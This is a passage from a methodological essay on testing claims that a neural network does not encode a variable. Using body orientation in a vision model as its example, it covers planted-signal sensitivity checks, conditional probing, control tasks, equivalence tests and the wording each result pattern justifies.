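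A planted signal tests only the steps after the point where the researcher adds it. A signal added to the pooled vector can't show whether pooling would have destroyed it, so the researcher should add it to the patches that cover the person. Using computer-generated people with known orientations would be an even fuller test, but nobody would know in advance whether the model encodes those orientations.

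The result also holds only for the form of signal planted, as in the earlier test on the language model Cloe. The researcher can plant a product as well as a linear signal, for instance by multiplying t by +1 when the person is on one side of the picture and by −1 when the person is on the other.

The detection floor, the weakest signal the procedure can detect, must then be low enough to support the claim. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, tested whether 15 measurements of a partly trained network could identify another network that would respond in the same way to a change in training. The measurements gave no reliable advantage. Truong's procedure detected a planted linear signal only when it was substantially stronger than the linear signal in the real measurements. Truong concludes that insensitivity is unlikely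 to explain the null result, but this floor seems to be evidence against that conclusion, because the procedure could have missed a signal as weak as the real one.

### Baselines and conditional probing

A probe may also score somewhat above chance without reading orientation from the model. For example, it might score 0.3 because people in offices tend to face each other. Baselines show how much of that score the researcher could get without the trained model.

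Raw pixels are one baseline, and an untrained network with the same architecture is another. If a probe does as well on the untrained network as on the trained one, orientation is still decodable, but training hasn't made it any easier to decode. A baseline needs as much tuning as the probe it is compared with. Shkolnikov's pixel probe scored far below an R² of 0, which is roughly what a ridge probe gets when its penalty is large enough that it predicts the average. The pixel probe was therefore probably badly tuned, and its score may understate how much can be decoded from the pixels.

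The most important baseline for body orientation is a probe that receives only the confounds, such as the type of scene and the distance between the people. The usual comparison subtracts its score from the score of a probe on the representation. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, point out that this can hide information. They instead calculate

score on [B, h] − score on [B, 0]

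where B holds the baseline's values and h is the representation. The zeros merely fill the places where h would go. The difference is what h adds to B.

Suppose the confounds explain 70% of the variance in orientation, and the representation encodes only the other 30%. The usual comparison subtracts the confounds' R² from the representation's, giving 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, which looks like a failure. Conditional probing subtracts the confounds' R² from the R² of the confounds and representation together, giving 1.0 − 0.7 = 0.3. If the representation instead encodes only what the confounds explain, an ordinary probe reaches an R² of 0.7, but the conditional score is 0.

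Information about parts of speech had seemed to fade in the later layers of RoBERTa, a language model. When Hewitt and colleagues used the input word vectors as the baseline, they found that only the information already in those vectors faded. The information the network added from context remained readable in much deeper layers.

Qin and Isik also ran a conditional test, using grouped ridge regression, but they measured what pose adds to a vision model when predicting ratings. A test of whether the model encodes orientation should instead predict orientation and measure what the model adds to the confounds. Separate penalties would still be useful, since the conditional score can come out negative without them.

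Truong checked for confounds another way. The 15 measurements seemed to improve the matching of networks by 16.1% over using only the size of the weights and the loss. Truong then shuffled the part of the measurements that those two quantities didn't predict, and 30% of the shuffled versions did at least as well. To check a probe for orientation, the researcher could shuffle the part of the representation that scene type and distance don't predict. If the score hardly changes, the probe was probably relying on those confounds.

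None of these methods can separate variables that always vary together. If everyone in an office faces a colleague and everyone in a street faces away, the conditional score is zero regardless of what the model encodes. The researcher then needs different data, such as the matched pictures in the driving study, which differed only in direction.

### Control tasks

A powerful probe can also succeed by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by giving each distinct word a random part of speech that stayed the same in every sentence. A probe can do well on this control task only by recognising each word and remembering its label. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

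| Probe on the language model ELMo | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger network scored only 0.1 points higher on the real task but was far better at memorising. Shrinking its hidden layer reduced the memorising and barely lowered its score on the real task.

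The equivalent for body orientation is to give each person in a dataset a random direction and keep it the same in all their pictures. A high score would mean that the probe was recognising people. This would be a useful check on Shkolnikov's gaze probes, because the same 15 people appear in his training and test images. His own control shuffled the labels across all the images, which also broke the link between label and person, so it couldn't detect this kind of memorising. The control task isn't needed if each person appears only once, because memorising people wouldn't help the probe on new clips.

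Control tasks guard against claiming that a variable is present when it isn't. They matter for a claim of absence when linear probes fail but a larger probe succeeds, because the researcher must then decide whether that success counts. Low selectivity alone is a poor reason to dismiss the larger probe's success. Pimentel and colleagues object that the best model for a control task is a pure memoriser, so the task is unlike real language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a probe that scored 74.48% on a control task, which made it look the least selective of those compared, although another test had indicated the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a representation can't help a probe learn random labels. Testing the probe on people who weren't in the training data is a more direct check.

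### Showing that a score is negligible

A researcher can't call a low score zero just because it isn't statistically significant. *Outcome Monitors* (2026), on how AI agents recover when their tools fail silently, reports six null results along with the smallest difference that each comparison had an 80% chance of detecting. These differences ranged from 17 to 23 percentage points, and the paper says the null results "cannot be interpreted as equivalence". Similarly, a measured correlation of 0.10 on 47 clips is compatible with true values from about −0.19 to 0.38.

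Equivalence testing puts the burden of proof on the claim that there is no effect. The researcher names in advance the largest correlation that would count as negligible, then shows that the true value is smaller. For a test at the 5% level, the 90% interval must lie entirely inside the limits. (It is 90% because the method consists of two one-sided tests, each at 5%.)

Suppose the limit is 0.1, which corresponds to 1% of the variance. If the measured correlation is exactly 0, the interval fits when

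1.645/√(n − 3) < atanh 0.1 ≈ 0.1003

Showing that the true correlation is within 0.1 of zero takes about 272 test clips if the measured correlation is exactly 0, which hardly any experiment will find. If the measured correlation is 0.05, it takes about 1,070. A researcher who wants an 80% chance of passing this test when the true correlation is 0 should plan for about 850. With 47 clips, a measured correlation of exactly 0 shows only that the true value is within about 0.24 of zero.

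The limit should depend on what the representation is for. Shkolnikov used equivalence tests to compare encoders and chose a limit of 0.03 in R², reasoning that encoders closer than that are interchangeable in practice. If the claim covers every layer, every layer must pass the test. This doesn't require the usual correction for multiple tests, because the claim is rejected if even one layer fails.

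The interval leaves out variation from the training set. In Braun's simulations, a method that left out this variation by keeping the fitted probe fixed gave false alarms up to 9% of the time, compared with 2% for one that refitted the probe. A general claim about linear probes trained on 177 clips would require repeating the test with different training sets.

A broken probe would easily pass an equivalence test, since its predictions are unrelated to orientation. The test can show that a score is close to zero, but only a positive control can show that the score would have been higher if the model had encoded orientation.

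### Whether absence can be tested at all

A sceptic can object that no list of failed probes could establish absence, because almost every variable is present in the strict sense. Hewitt and Liang note that a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from a representation that preserves its input.

The objection is right about strict absence, but people who use a representation rarely need to know whether a variable is strictly absent. Hewitt and colleagues conclude that measuring total information is not the goal of probing. Someone with 5,000 labelled pictures who wants to predict pedestrians' headings from a frozen encoder needs to know whether a small probe can do it with that much data. Researchers can test a claim of this kind, and a later experiment can refute it.

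A claim of absence that holds only for certain probes is less reassuring when someone else might build a better probe, for instance to extract private information. Such a claim also doesn't show that the model can't use the variable.

The table gives the strongest wording that each pattern of results justifies.

| Pattern of results | Strongest justified wording |
|---|---|
| A linear probe on averaged features scores at chance, and the researcher tried nothing else | "Not linearly decodable from averaged features with 177 examples" |
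| The probe also fails on a network trained to output orientation | "The test was inconclusive" |
| The score is low but still rising with training size | "Not yet recovered with this many examples" |
| Probes fail on averaged features but succeed on separate patches | "Decodable from the patches, but not from their average by the probes tried" |
| Linear probes fail, and a small non-linear probe succeeds on new people and scenes | "Decodable, but not by the linear probes tried" |
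| The probe beats chance, but the representation adds nothing measurable to scene type and distance | "No evidence of orientation beyond what scene type and distance predict" |
| Linear probes at every layer pass an equivalence test, and they detect a planted linear signal | "Linear probes with this much data recover a negligible amount from any layer" |
| Linear and non-linear probes fail at every layer, with and without pooling, and they detect planted signals of a stated strength and form | "Not recovered by any probe tried, though the same probes recover a planted signal" |
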